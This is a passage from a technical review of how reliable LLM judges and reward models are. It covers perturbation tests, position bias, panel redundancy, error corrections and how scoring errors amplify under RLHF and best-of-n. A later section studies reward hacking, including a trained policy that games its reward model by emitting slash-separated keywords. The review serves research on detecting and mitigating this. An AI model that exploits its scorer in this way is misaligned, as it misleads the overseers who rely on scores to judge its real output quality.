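
Nobody has had people check the assumption that the two instructions in each of the current version's forty pairs mean the same thing. All forty pairs are published, though, and the instructions in each pair differ only slightly.

### Changing the responses

*JudgeSense* changes only the instructions, while *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) changes the response that the judge grades. Its software adds blank lines, spaces or indentation, paraphrases the response, and makes it longer or shorter. It also makes changes that should alter the verdict. In the label-flip test, it rewrites the response so that the correct verdict reverses.

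GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick judged student essays with grades from 1 to 6 and two sets of responses to harmful requests, HarmBench and FORTRESS. On those two sets, the judges mostly answer yes or no. The table shows how often the judges gave the expected verdict, averaged over all four.

| Change to the response | Essays | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
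| None, graded repeatedly | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout, average of three tests | 42.5% | 55.6% | 78.3% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Shorter version | 47.5% | not reported | 72.5% |
| Correct verdict reversed | not tested | 63.3% | 50.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes reduce judges' performance more than paraphrasing does. The essay results don't establish this, because the judges did no better on unchanged essays than on reformatted ones. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing had the larger effect. The score for a changed response compares the judge's verdict with the correct label, not with its verdict on the original. A judge that consistently gives an essay the same wrong grade therefore fails every test on that essay, so the table reflects accuracy at least as much as stability.

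The samples are also very small. Each test used ten items, although HarmBench scores such as 53.33% imply fifteen. With ten items, changing one verdict moves a judge's score by 10 points.

The label-flip test is valuable because an insensitive judge cannot pass it. On FORTRESS, the judges gave the right verdict for only half of the reversed responses. Dev and colleagues also planted rule violations in records of AI agents carrying out tasks. Three judges gave the right verdict on 14 of 16 altered records, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 11.

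### Adding misleading features

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, study changes designed to favour the worse of two responses, whereas paraphrasing and reformatting aren't meant to favour either. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers 12 features that should not affect a verdict. For seven of them, including length, a confident tone and attractive formatting, a language model adds the feature to the worse response and removes it from the better one. Other tests add a claim that most people prefer the worse response, put the worse response first, or insert a statement of the writer's gender or race into the better response. When a test changes the responses themselves, a second model discards pairs in which the better response no longer seems better.

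Zhou and colleagues tested eleven LLM judges and seven reward models on up to 4,504 pairs. Their test is harsher than most of the changes in the study by Wu and colleagues, which affected both responses alike. Their main measure is the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong. They also count wrong verdicts that become correct, which lets them calculate the net loss of accuracy.

| Scorer | Correct verdicts that became wrong | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net loss of accuracy (points) |
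|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.2% | 384 | 291 | 2.1 |
| o4-mini | 12.3% | 476 | 273 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.2% | 766 | 303 | 10.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 | 21.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4% | 288 | 243 | 1.5 |

The first column does not correct for repeat noise, which alone would turn about as many wrong verdicts right as right verdicts wrong. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the changes are so lopsided that the misleading features must have caused most of them. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two counts are much closer, and many of the changes may be unrelated to the features. The difference between the counts is still too large to be chance, according to the test that Zhou and colleagues used.

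The Skywork model is a reward model, so it has almost no repeat noise, and the edits caused nearly all of its 531 changed preferences. These preferences moved towards and away from the misleading feature almost equally often (p = 0.056).

### The order of the responses

Swapping the order of two responses is the safest perturbation, because it leaves both texts intact and the better response stays better. It also works on any benchmark made of pairs, so it was the only test of robustness or content that *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* could run in the same way on all six of its benchmarks. The paper counts a judge as robust on a pair only if the judge picks the better response in both orders. A judge that always chose the first response would score 0%, and one that guessed at random would score about 25%.

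On JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs with objectively correct answers, the seven judges' scores ranged from 35.7% for GPT-4o-mini to 86.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-4o at 51.1%. On JudgeBench-Pro, whose pairs contain deliberately misleading features, the judges scored an average of 30.7 points lower. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 66.4% to about 16%, which is worse than guessing.

The judges ranked similarly on all six benchmarks, with rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks averaging 0.87 and never falling below 0.71. Position robustness seems to carry over from one benchmark to another, but the score also depends on accuracy. A judge that ignores order completely but is right on only 70% of pairs scores 70%, so the stable ranking may partly reflect which judges are more accurate in general.

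JudgeBiasBench measures the effect of order more directly, by showing the better response first and then moving it to second place. Of the verdicts that were correct before the swap, 7.9% became wrong for DeepSeek-R1, 9.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 25.4% for Kimi K2, 45.8% for Qwen3-8B and 52.8% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. This test mainly detects a preference for first place. A judge that favours second place would tend to gain correct verdicts from the swap, so it could score well despite its bias.

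### Ratings or choices

Unlike a judge that chooses between two responses, a judge that rates each response separately cannot favour one because of its position. However, ratings changed more often than two-way answers in *JudgeSense*, at least partly because they have more values to change to. These changes matter little in averages over many items, as long as they go in both directions, but they matter more when someone compares two individual ratings.

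Yagubyan had the same judges rate responses and choose between them. The average ratings of the two responses to a question differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, on a scale from 1 to 10, yet the judges often kept choosing the same response. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can exaggerate differences that hardly exist. However, the ratings averaged 9.3 and 9.4, which left little room at the top of the scale for a real difference to show. Without human verdicts on the same pairs, the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

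Pairwise choices were probably more repeatable than ratings. A single choice matched the judge's most common verdict about 86% of the time. A judge's ratings of the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.60, so the difference between two ratings has a standard deviation of about 0.85. With an average gap of 0.19 to 0.36 between responses, and assuming normally distributed noise, one rating of each response would put the usual favourite ahead only about 59% to 66% of the time.

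### Stability without accuracy

The *JudgeSense* score does not depend on whether verdicts are correct, so a judge that always answered "yes" would score perfectly. Bellibatlu therefore checks separately that no judge gives nearly constant answers and that the judges can do the tasks. On factuality, the most accurate judge was right 96.0% of the time. The judges agreed least with people on coherence, which also had the least stable verdicts. The best judge on that task matched the rounded average of the human ratings for only 45.2% of the summaries, while always answering 4 would have matched 34.8%.

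Agreement between repeated gradings can create false confidence. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that judges gave essays similar scores each time, but some judges scored too high and others too low. In the paper's words, "replication sharpens a biased estimate". Lowering the temperature didn't help much, since the judges' average severity moved by at most 9 points on a 1,000-point scale between temperatures 0 and 0.7.

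A stable error can change a judge's ranking if it affects only some responses. If the judge gives every essay one point too few, the ranking is still right, and comparing its scores with a few human grades is enough to correct them. On a set of 139 difficult pairs in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy (76.3%) and the highest position robustness (71.2%). But when the worse response left out an important qualification, it picked the better one only 36.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for Llama-3.3-70B. There were only 30 such pairs, so the gap is uncertain. If a judge consistently overlooks omissions, asking it again or swapping the order of the responses will reproduce the error.

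## How an error in a score changes what is selected or learned

The harm from a scoring error depends on how people use the score. In reinforcement learning, an error of 0.1 can make a response seven times as likely relative to its alternatives. In best-of-n selection, an error matters only if it changes which response ranks first. In an average over many responses, errors in opposite directions cancel, leaving only the error common to all the scores.

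### An error in the exponent

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective, with its KL penalty weighted by β, is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

summed over all possible responses y. To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z, and substituting this into the objective leaves

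β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only if π equals π*, so the optimal policy is π*.

Suppose the reward model overrates one response by δ and scores all others correctly. The odds of that response against all the others grow by a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 0.1, the factor is 1.2 at β = 0.5 and 7.4 at β = 0.05. At β = 0.05, a response that should appear 1% of the time appears 6.9% of the time, and one that should appear half the time appears 88% of the time.

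Under the optimal policy for a KL penalty with weight β, an error of one unit in a response's score changes its log-odds against any other response by 1/β, so 1/β acts as an absolute condition number. Its value depends on the unit of the rewards. An error common to all responses cancels when the policy is normalized, so only errors in the differences between scores matter, and their effect depends on their size relative to β. If a paraphrase scores 0.1 higher than the original with no change in meaning, the optimal policy at β = 0.05 multiplies the odds of the paraphrase against the original by exp(0.1/0.05) ≈ 7.4.

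Such a shift need not make the responses worse. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact formula for the loss in true quality. Let ε be the proxy reward (the learned score) minus the gold reward r* (the true quality). Their formula can be rearranged to

loss = −Cov(r*, exp(ε/β)) / E[exp(ε/β)]

where the covariance and the average are over responses from the policy that would be optimal for the gold reward. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the covariance is zero. The policy then picks up odd wordings and moves further from the reference model, but its responses are as good as before. Quality falls if the overrated responses tend to be the worse ones. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the loss as growing exponentially with the error. Strictly, it is the odds that grow exponentially, because the loss can never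 exceed the range of the gold reward.

Actual training also stops short of the optimum. On a set of safety prompts, Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated that the score could rise by at most 2.76 within the range of KL divergences they examined. Best-of-n with up to 10,000 samples raised it by 2.72, while the best runs of two common reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and PPO, raised it by 2.12 and 2.08. The factor exp(δ/β) describes the optimum of the objective, and a particular run may end well short of it.

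### Small on average, large where it matters

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also bound the loss by the mean-square error of the scores:

loss ≤ (1/β) · exp(2B/β) · SD(r*) · √E[(r − r*)²]

SD(r*) is the standard deviation of the gold reward, and the last factor is the root-mean-square error of the proxy reward r. Both are computed over responses from the base model, which is the reference model here. The bound applies to one prompt at a time and assumes that both rewards lie between −B and B and that training reaches the exact optimum. The proof also works with the standard deviation of the error in place of its root mean square.

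The exponential factor makes the bound much less useful when β is small. For B = 1, the product of the first two factors is 7.4 at β = 1, 109 at β = 0.5 and about 5 × 10¹⁸ at β = 0.05. The loss cannot exceed 2 when B = 1, so at β = 0.05 the bound is uninformative unless the error is almost exactly zero.

An example shows why a bound based on average error has to be so weak. Suppose ordinary responses have a gold reward and a score of 0, but one in a million responses from the base model is nonsense with a gold reward of −1 and a score of +1. The root-mean-square error is only 0.002, and a test on several thousand responses would almost certainly miss the problem. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy writes the nonsense about seven times in a million. At β = 0.05, the odds of nonsense grow by a factor of exp(20), or about 485 million, and the policy writes it 99.8% of the time. The average error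 doesn't reflect this because it weights responses by how often the base model writes them, while the optimal policy concentrates on those that score highest.

This difficulty arises with more than one training method. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a lower bound on the loss for any algorithm that works from samples and an imperfect reward model. The bound depends on the mean-square error and on coverage, which is roughly how well the base model's samples represent the responses that a better policy would give. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues that mean-square error is an unnatural measure for best-of-n, because multiplying all scores by a positive constant changes the error but not the choice. It proves that best-of-n is optimal if error is measured by pairwise win rates instead. The objection is weaker for RLHF with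 a fixed β, where the size of the scores affects the result.

Preference data can leave large errors of this kind undetected. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an example in which annotators compare refusals only with other refusals, and helpful answers only with other helpful answers. Adding 0.1 to the score of every refusal and subtracting 0.1 from the score of every helpful answer leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, but at β = 0.05 it multiplies the odds of a refusal over a helpful answer by exp(4), or about 55. They conclude that reward models should learn from how strongly people prefer a response, not only from which one they prefer. Here, though, some ordinary comparisons between refusals and helpful answers would also correct the offset.

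### Choosing the best response to one prompt

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with a trusted measure of quality over a whole dataset. A judge can raise this correlation by giving higher scores on prompts where responses are generally better, or by giving higher scores to the better responses to a given prompt. Only the second helps in best-of-n selection, where all the candidates answer the same prompt.

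*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compares how well a judge's scores match reference scores across all responses and among responses to the same prompt. GPT-5 rated four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. The responses came from Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. Quality was measured by a reference score released with the data. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over all responses, but only 0.27 after each prompt's average was subtracted from both.

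Only 26% of the variance in the judge's scores and 19% of the variance in the reference scores came from differences between responses to the same prompt. The within-prompt correlation of 0.27 therefore contributes 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or 0.06, to the overall correlation of 0.47. A judge that could not rank responses to the same prompt at all could still have reached an overall correlation of 0.41.

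Choosing the response that the judge scored highest gave 21.0% of the improvement that a perfect choice would give over a random one. The judge picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Landesberg repeated the test with five other judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Correlation over all responses | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible improvement |
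|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Part of the problem in the main experiment was too little sensitivity. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 66.5% of the pairs that shared a prompt. When Landesberg asked it to compare two responses directly, the share of the possible improvement it achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2% on the same 7,000 pairs. But in a stricter test that used four candidates and counted the extra calls, comparing every pair did worse than scoring.

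Recalibrating the scores with an order-preserving adjustment raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average across the judges, but hardly changed the quality of the chosen responses because it seldom changed which response came first. The overall correlation is also easy to inflate by including bad responses in the test. Adding one deliberately unhelpful response per prompt raised it from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the other four apart.

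These candidates came from several models or system prompts, whereas best-of-n usually draws them all from one. In a pilot that drew them from a single source, the overall correlation was 0.70, but selection achieved only 2.2% of the possible improvement. The pilot covered only 24 prompts, so this figure is very uncertain. Reward models are less prone to this gap between correlation and selection, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on margins between responses to the same prompt.

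### When more samples help and when they hurt

A larger n gives the scorer more good responses to find, but also more responses that it overrates. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analyse this trade-off in a model simple enough to solve. The right answer to a question is a number. A generator makes k guesses from a normal distribution, and a judge scores each guess y by

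r(y) = −(y − a)²

where a is the judge's own, possibly wrong, idea of the answer. The procedure then picks a guess with probability proportional to exp(r/T). At temperature T = 0 it always takes the highest-scoring guess, which is best-of-n with n = k. For a positive T and very many guesses, the output follows the optimal RLHF policy with T in place of β.

Suppose the right answer is 0 and the guesses have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single guess then has an expected squared error of 1. If the judge is perfect (a = 0), the error of best-of-k is about π/k² for large k, so doubling the number of guesses cuts the error to a quarter. If the judge is slightly wrong, say a = 0.5, the chosen guess approaches 0.5 as k grows and the error approaches 0.25, which is still much lower than that of a single guess.

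With a = 1.5, adding guesses eventually increases the expected error, from 0.93 with two guesses to 1.12 with three and towards 2.25 as their number grows. Choosing less strictly, at a temperature of 7, reduces the error with very many guesses to 0.89, lower than best-of-k achieves with any number of guesses. In general, as k grows at zero temperature, best-of-k ends up better than a single guess only if the judge's own answer has a smaller squared error than the generator's average guess.

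Halder and Pehlevan also find that a less accurate judge can select better answers than a more accurate one. If the generator's answers are too low on average and the temperature is above zero, a judge whose own answer is slightly too high selects better, because its error offsets the generator's bias.

Halder and Pehlevan found similar patterns with language models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered grade-school maths problems, and a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model judged the answers. Accuracy peaked at a finite number of samples and at a temperature above zero. With a reward model trained to check each step of a solution, errors kept falling as the number of samples, k, rose, though more slowly than 1/k². Halder and Pehlevan treat these experiments as qualitative support because language-model answers are not normally distributed numbers.

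### Why nine judges can be worth two

People often ask several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel. Suppose each of k judges has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error adds up k variances and k(k − 1) covariances:

(1/k²) · [kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] = σ² · [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

With n independent judges it would be σ²/n. The panel is therefore worth

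n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent judges, and however many join, n_eff never exceeds 1/ρ.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured ρ, the average correlation between judges' errors, for nine language models from seven developers. The models judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority verdict of 100 people counted as the right answer. ρ was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. Judges from the same developer had only slightly more similar errors than judges from different ones.

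A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Weighting the judges by their estimated reliability barely improved on the majority vote. Kohli calculated that a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

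Some of these shared errors may come from ambiguous sentences on which people also disagree. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, where the judges chose between two responses, it was worth 1.99 votes.

The number of effective votes measures redundancy, not accuracy, so nine judges that guessed at random would count as nine full votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) shows this with real panels. Ten judges based on small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21 and counted as 3.5 votes, while GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56 and counted as only 1.4. Yet on 400 RewardBench pairs, the majority vote of those three was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 60.3% for the ten small judges, counting ties as errors. Adding small judges to a panel of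 six frontier models doubled the number of effective votes and raised accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, which was still below the accuracy of the three-model panel.

Redundancy among judges matters most in calculating how certain a result is. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.206, treating all votes as independent understates the variance by a factor of 2.85. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs from one part of RewardBench. In 28% of these samples, a test that counted 1,000 separate votes found a significant difference that a test counting 100 pairs did not.

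Averaging one judge's verdicts over several wordings of the instruction likewise removes errors that vary with the wording but not those that persist across all of them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a similar result for averages of n reward models. If the models' errors are independent and average to zero, the loss in true reward shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. If the models share a bias, training converges to the policy that is optimal for the biased score.

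### Correcting an average for the judge's errors

If a judge's error rates are known, one can correct its average verdict. Let θ be the true share of correct responses, q₁ the share of correct responses that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of wrong responses that it rejects. The judge then accepts a share

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for LLM judges:

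θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose that, measured against human labels, a judge accepts 90% of correct responses and rejects 80% of wrong ones. If it accepts 69% of a model's responses, the estimated share that are correct, after adjusting for the judge's errors, is (0.69 + 0.80 − 1)/0.70, or 70%.

The denominator is Youden's J, so the correction multiplies an error in p by 1/J. With J = 0.7, an error of one percentage point in p becomes 1.4 points in the result, and with J = 0.1 it becomes 10. At J = 0 the judge's verdicts carry no information and the formula divides by zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes that case and assumes that the human-labelled sample is independent of the responses under test.

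The most questionable assumption is that the judge's error rates stay the same for the responses under test. Suppose the judge from the example evaluates a second model that gives correct responses 65% of the time. This model's mistakes are more convincing, so the judge rejects only 60% of them. The judge accepts 72.5% of the model's responses, and correcting with the old error rates gives 75%. The second model therefore appears better than the first, although it is worse.

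Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate with the wrong sign. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model, which requires more human labels. Even then, small changes can reverse a near-tie, just as dropping two votes can change the leader on some leaderboards.

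When human labels are scarce, the estimates of q₀ and q₁ are noisy. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* therefore estimates them together with θ and restricts them to ranges that are plausible given the human labels. This adds a small bias but reduces variance, and it lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the strongest methods that treat all responses alike. None of these corrections would improve best-of-n selection, because they adjust an average and don't change individual verdicts.

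## Training runs that test whether fragile scores cause reward hacking

Reward hacking is optimisation that raises the learned score while true quality stalls or falls. One hypothesis is that it happens because training exploits fragile scores, meaning scores whose order would reverse if the scorer changed slightly. For this to be true, fragile scores must be wrong more often than others, and their errors must build up during training instead of averaging out. Giving fragile scores less weight during training should then produce better responses with the same reward model.

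### A gold reward model in place of people

Testing whether fragile scores cause reward hacking requires measuring true quality throughout training, and human ratings are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then trained the policy on a proxy's scores alone and used the gold model's scores only to monitor the policy's responses.

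As optimisation continued, the gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the weight of the KL penalty). The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose it from experiments with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Adding a KL penalty in reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

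Errors unrelated to quality would not produce such a fall, as the formula of Monteiro Paes and colleagues also implies. Gao and colleagues show that if the gold reward and the noise added to it are independent and normally distributed, raising the proxy reward by one unit through selection raises the expected gold reward by Var(gold)/[Var(gold) + Var(noise)]. Quality then still rises, but more slowly than the score, so the hypothesis holds only if fragile scores err in favour of worse responses.

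A lack of data could also limit training, whether or not scores are fragile. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The improvement in gold reward grew roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. By this rule, doubling the comparisons from 300,000 to 600,000 raises the limit set by the data by less than 3%. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results, though it includes no measure of how sensitive the proxies were.

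### When a small change reverses an update

Ono and colleagues built the hypothesis into a training method, Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO). It starts from a common form of reinforcement learning in which the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt. The advantage of response j is its score minus the group's mean score:

A_j = r_j − r̄

A training step on response j alone changes that response's log probability by about η · A_j · ‖∇ log π(y_j)‖², where η is the learning rate and A_j is the advantage. The learning rate and the squared norm cannot be negative, so the sign of the advantage determines whether the response becomes more or less likely. If the reward model's scores give the advantage the wrong sign, training reinforces a response that it should suppress, or the reverse.

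Subtracting the group's mean score cancels the constant b in the linear head r = w · h + b. This leaves A_j = w · (h_j − h̄), where h_j is the hidden state for response j and h̄ the group's mean hidden state. Changing the head's weights by δ changes the advantage by δ · (h_j − h̄). By the same argument as for the distance to a flip, the smallest change that brings the advantage to zero has length

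Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

Ono and colleagues call this the certified sign-preservation radius. Randomized smoothing with normally distributed noise on those weights gives the same radius.

SignCert-PO then assumes that the true weights lie within some distance ε of the trained ones and replaces each advantage by its worst case, in which the advantage moves towards zero or past it. This worst case is the original advantage multiplied by

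1 − ε/Δ_j

For example, suppose four responses have scores of 3.0, 2.6, 1.6 and 0.8, with a mean of 2.0, and let ε be 0.24.

| Score | Advantage | Distance ‖h_j − h̄‖ | Radius Δ_j | Weight | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.20 | −0.2 | −0.20 |
| 2.6 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 1.6 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.4 | −0.16 |
| 0.8 | −1.2 | 4.0 | 0.30 | 0.2 | −0.24 |

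The first response has the highest score, but its hidden state is so unusual that a change of 0.20 in the head's weights would cancel its advantage. The method gives this response a negative weight, so training makes it less likely. Multiplying each advantage by its weight subtracts ε · ‖h_j − h̄‖ from the advantage's size, which in effect penalizes responses unlike the rest of their group. The user chooses a share q, and the method sets ε in each batch so that this share of the responses gets a negative weight.

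The radius describes changes to the scorer's parameters, not to the text, and it is exact only for changes to the head. Ono and colleagues prove that it is never smaller than the first-order estimate for changes to all parameters, so an advantage may be more fragile than its radius suggests. If one perturbs the hidden states instead, the radius becomes |A_j|/‖w‖. Since ‖w‖ is the same for every response, the most fragile responses are then those with scores closest to the group's mean.

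### What SignCert-PO achieved

Ono and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and to follow instructions (AlpacaFarm). Each proxy reward model started from the same base model as its policy. The gold model was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 for the two smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. The Skywork model was itself sensitive to format in Wu and colleagues' tests. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference response.

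| Task and policy | Before training | Standard | Ensemble | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 40.4% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 78.3% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 50.0% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 63.1% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
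| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 31.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 43.8% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

The ensemble method averages the scores of three reward models and subtracts a penalty for their disagreement. BSPO discourages responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. AdvPO penalises uncertain scores, estimating the uncertainty from the reward model's training data.

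SignCert-PO came first in five of the six settings, but its lead is clear in only two, Pythia 1B on TL;DR and Qwen2.5 1.5B on AlpacaFarm. In the other three, its lead over standard training or the best rival is small compared with the variation between runs, or the rival was run only once. In the sixth setting, Qwen2.5 1.5B on TL;DR, BSPO won by 12 points and SignCert-PO did no better than standard training.

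The large improvement with Pythia 1B also appeared under a judge unrelated to any of the models in training, so the gold model's own flaws don't explain it. That judge, Gemma-3-27B, rated the policy's summaries above the references 43.7% of the time after SignCert-PO and 13.3% of the time after standard training. The standard policy had learned to write strings of keywords separated by slashes.

SignCert-PO still needs the KL penalty. When Ono and colleagues lowered the penalty's weight β to 0.001, the gold reward collapsed under both SignCert-PO and standard training. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than standard training.

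### Are fragile scores the wrong ones?

The size of the improvement with Pythia 1B depends heavily on which points in training are compared. Standard training reached a win rate of 55.8% before declining to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1%. The gap between their peaks is therefore 6 percentage points instead of 39. Stopping at the peak requires a measure of true quality, which real training lacks, but Ono and colleagues also used such a measure to choose the settings for every method, including SignCert-PO, by comparing gold win rates on the evaluation prompts.

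The standard result may also be low because of the KL penalties that Ono and colleagues tried. They went from a β of 0.01 to 0.1 and skipped the values in between. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tried values between 0.03 and 0.08 in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards*, and reached 62.2% with standard training on the same task, with the same base model and gold reward model. Their reward model was also trained on more than twice as many comparisons, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference.

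Responses with a larger radius more often had an advantage of the same sign under the gold model, which supports the claim that fragile scores are less reliable. The radius also predicts other kinds of fragility. Ono and colleagues added random noise to all the reward model's parameters and, separately, to the embeddings of the input text, and counted how often each advantage's sign stayed the same. This frequency had a rank correlation with the radius of 0.72 for parameter noise and 0.67 for embedding noise. The embedding result suggests that scores fragile to changes in the head are often fragile to changes in the input too, although random noise in embeddings is not the same as rewording.

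These correlations are partly built in, because an advantage close to zero changes sign under almost any noise. To separate the two parts of the radius, Ono and colleagues weighted responses by |A_j| alone, ignoring how unusual their hidden states were. The win rate with Pythia 1B was 54.3%, which achieved 33 of the 39 points by which SignCert-PO beat standard training. Most of the benefit therefore came from giving less weight to responses with advantages near zero, rather than from finding scores that change unusually fast. In the paper's opening illustration, the responses that exploit the reward model have the highest scores and unusual hidden states, but in an actual run, the distance from the mean hidden state varied little between responses with high and low weights.

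The next table shows results on TL;DR for increasing values of q, the share of reversed responses. Accuracy here is how often the proxy and the gold model rank a pair of the policy's own responses in the same order, averaged over training.

| Share q | Pythia 1B, win rate | Pythia 1B, proxy accuracy | Qwen2.5 1.5B, win rate | Qwen2.5 1.5B, proxy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.0% | 52.9% | 66.9% | 65.8% |
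| 0.1 | 20.3% | 60.6% | 66.0% | 67.1% |
| 0.2 | 30.1% | 60.3% | 65.1% | 68.8% |
| 0.3 | 49.8% | 62.1% | 63.7% | 69.3% |
| 0.4 | 60.0% | 62.8% | 60.1% | 71.0% |
| 0.5 | 53.4% | 64.6% | 53.6% | 71.7% |

With Qwen2.5 1.5B, each increase in q made the proxy more accurate on the policy's responses but made the responses worse. Keeping the policy where scores are reliable can evidently do more harm than good if the reward model is already good enough. The same happened with Pythia 1B when Ono and colleagues trained its reward model on 20 times as much preference data. Standard training then won 64.1% of comparisons, more than SignCert-PO did at any value of q. SignCert-PO's proxy was most accurate at q = 0.4, where its win rate was lowest, at 43.0%. These are single runs, and the reward model was probably overfitted. With 10 times the original data, SignCert-PO won 77.9% of comparisons and standard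 training won 55.3%.

### Flat regions of policy space

Ackermann and colleagues look for fragility in the policy's parameters. They argue that a policy is likely to be exploiting errors if a small change in its own parameters would sharply lower its average score. Their method, gradient regularisation, therefore maximises

J(φ) − γ · ‖∇J(φ)‖²

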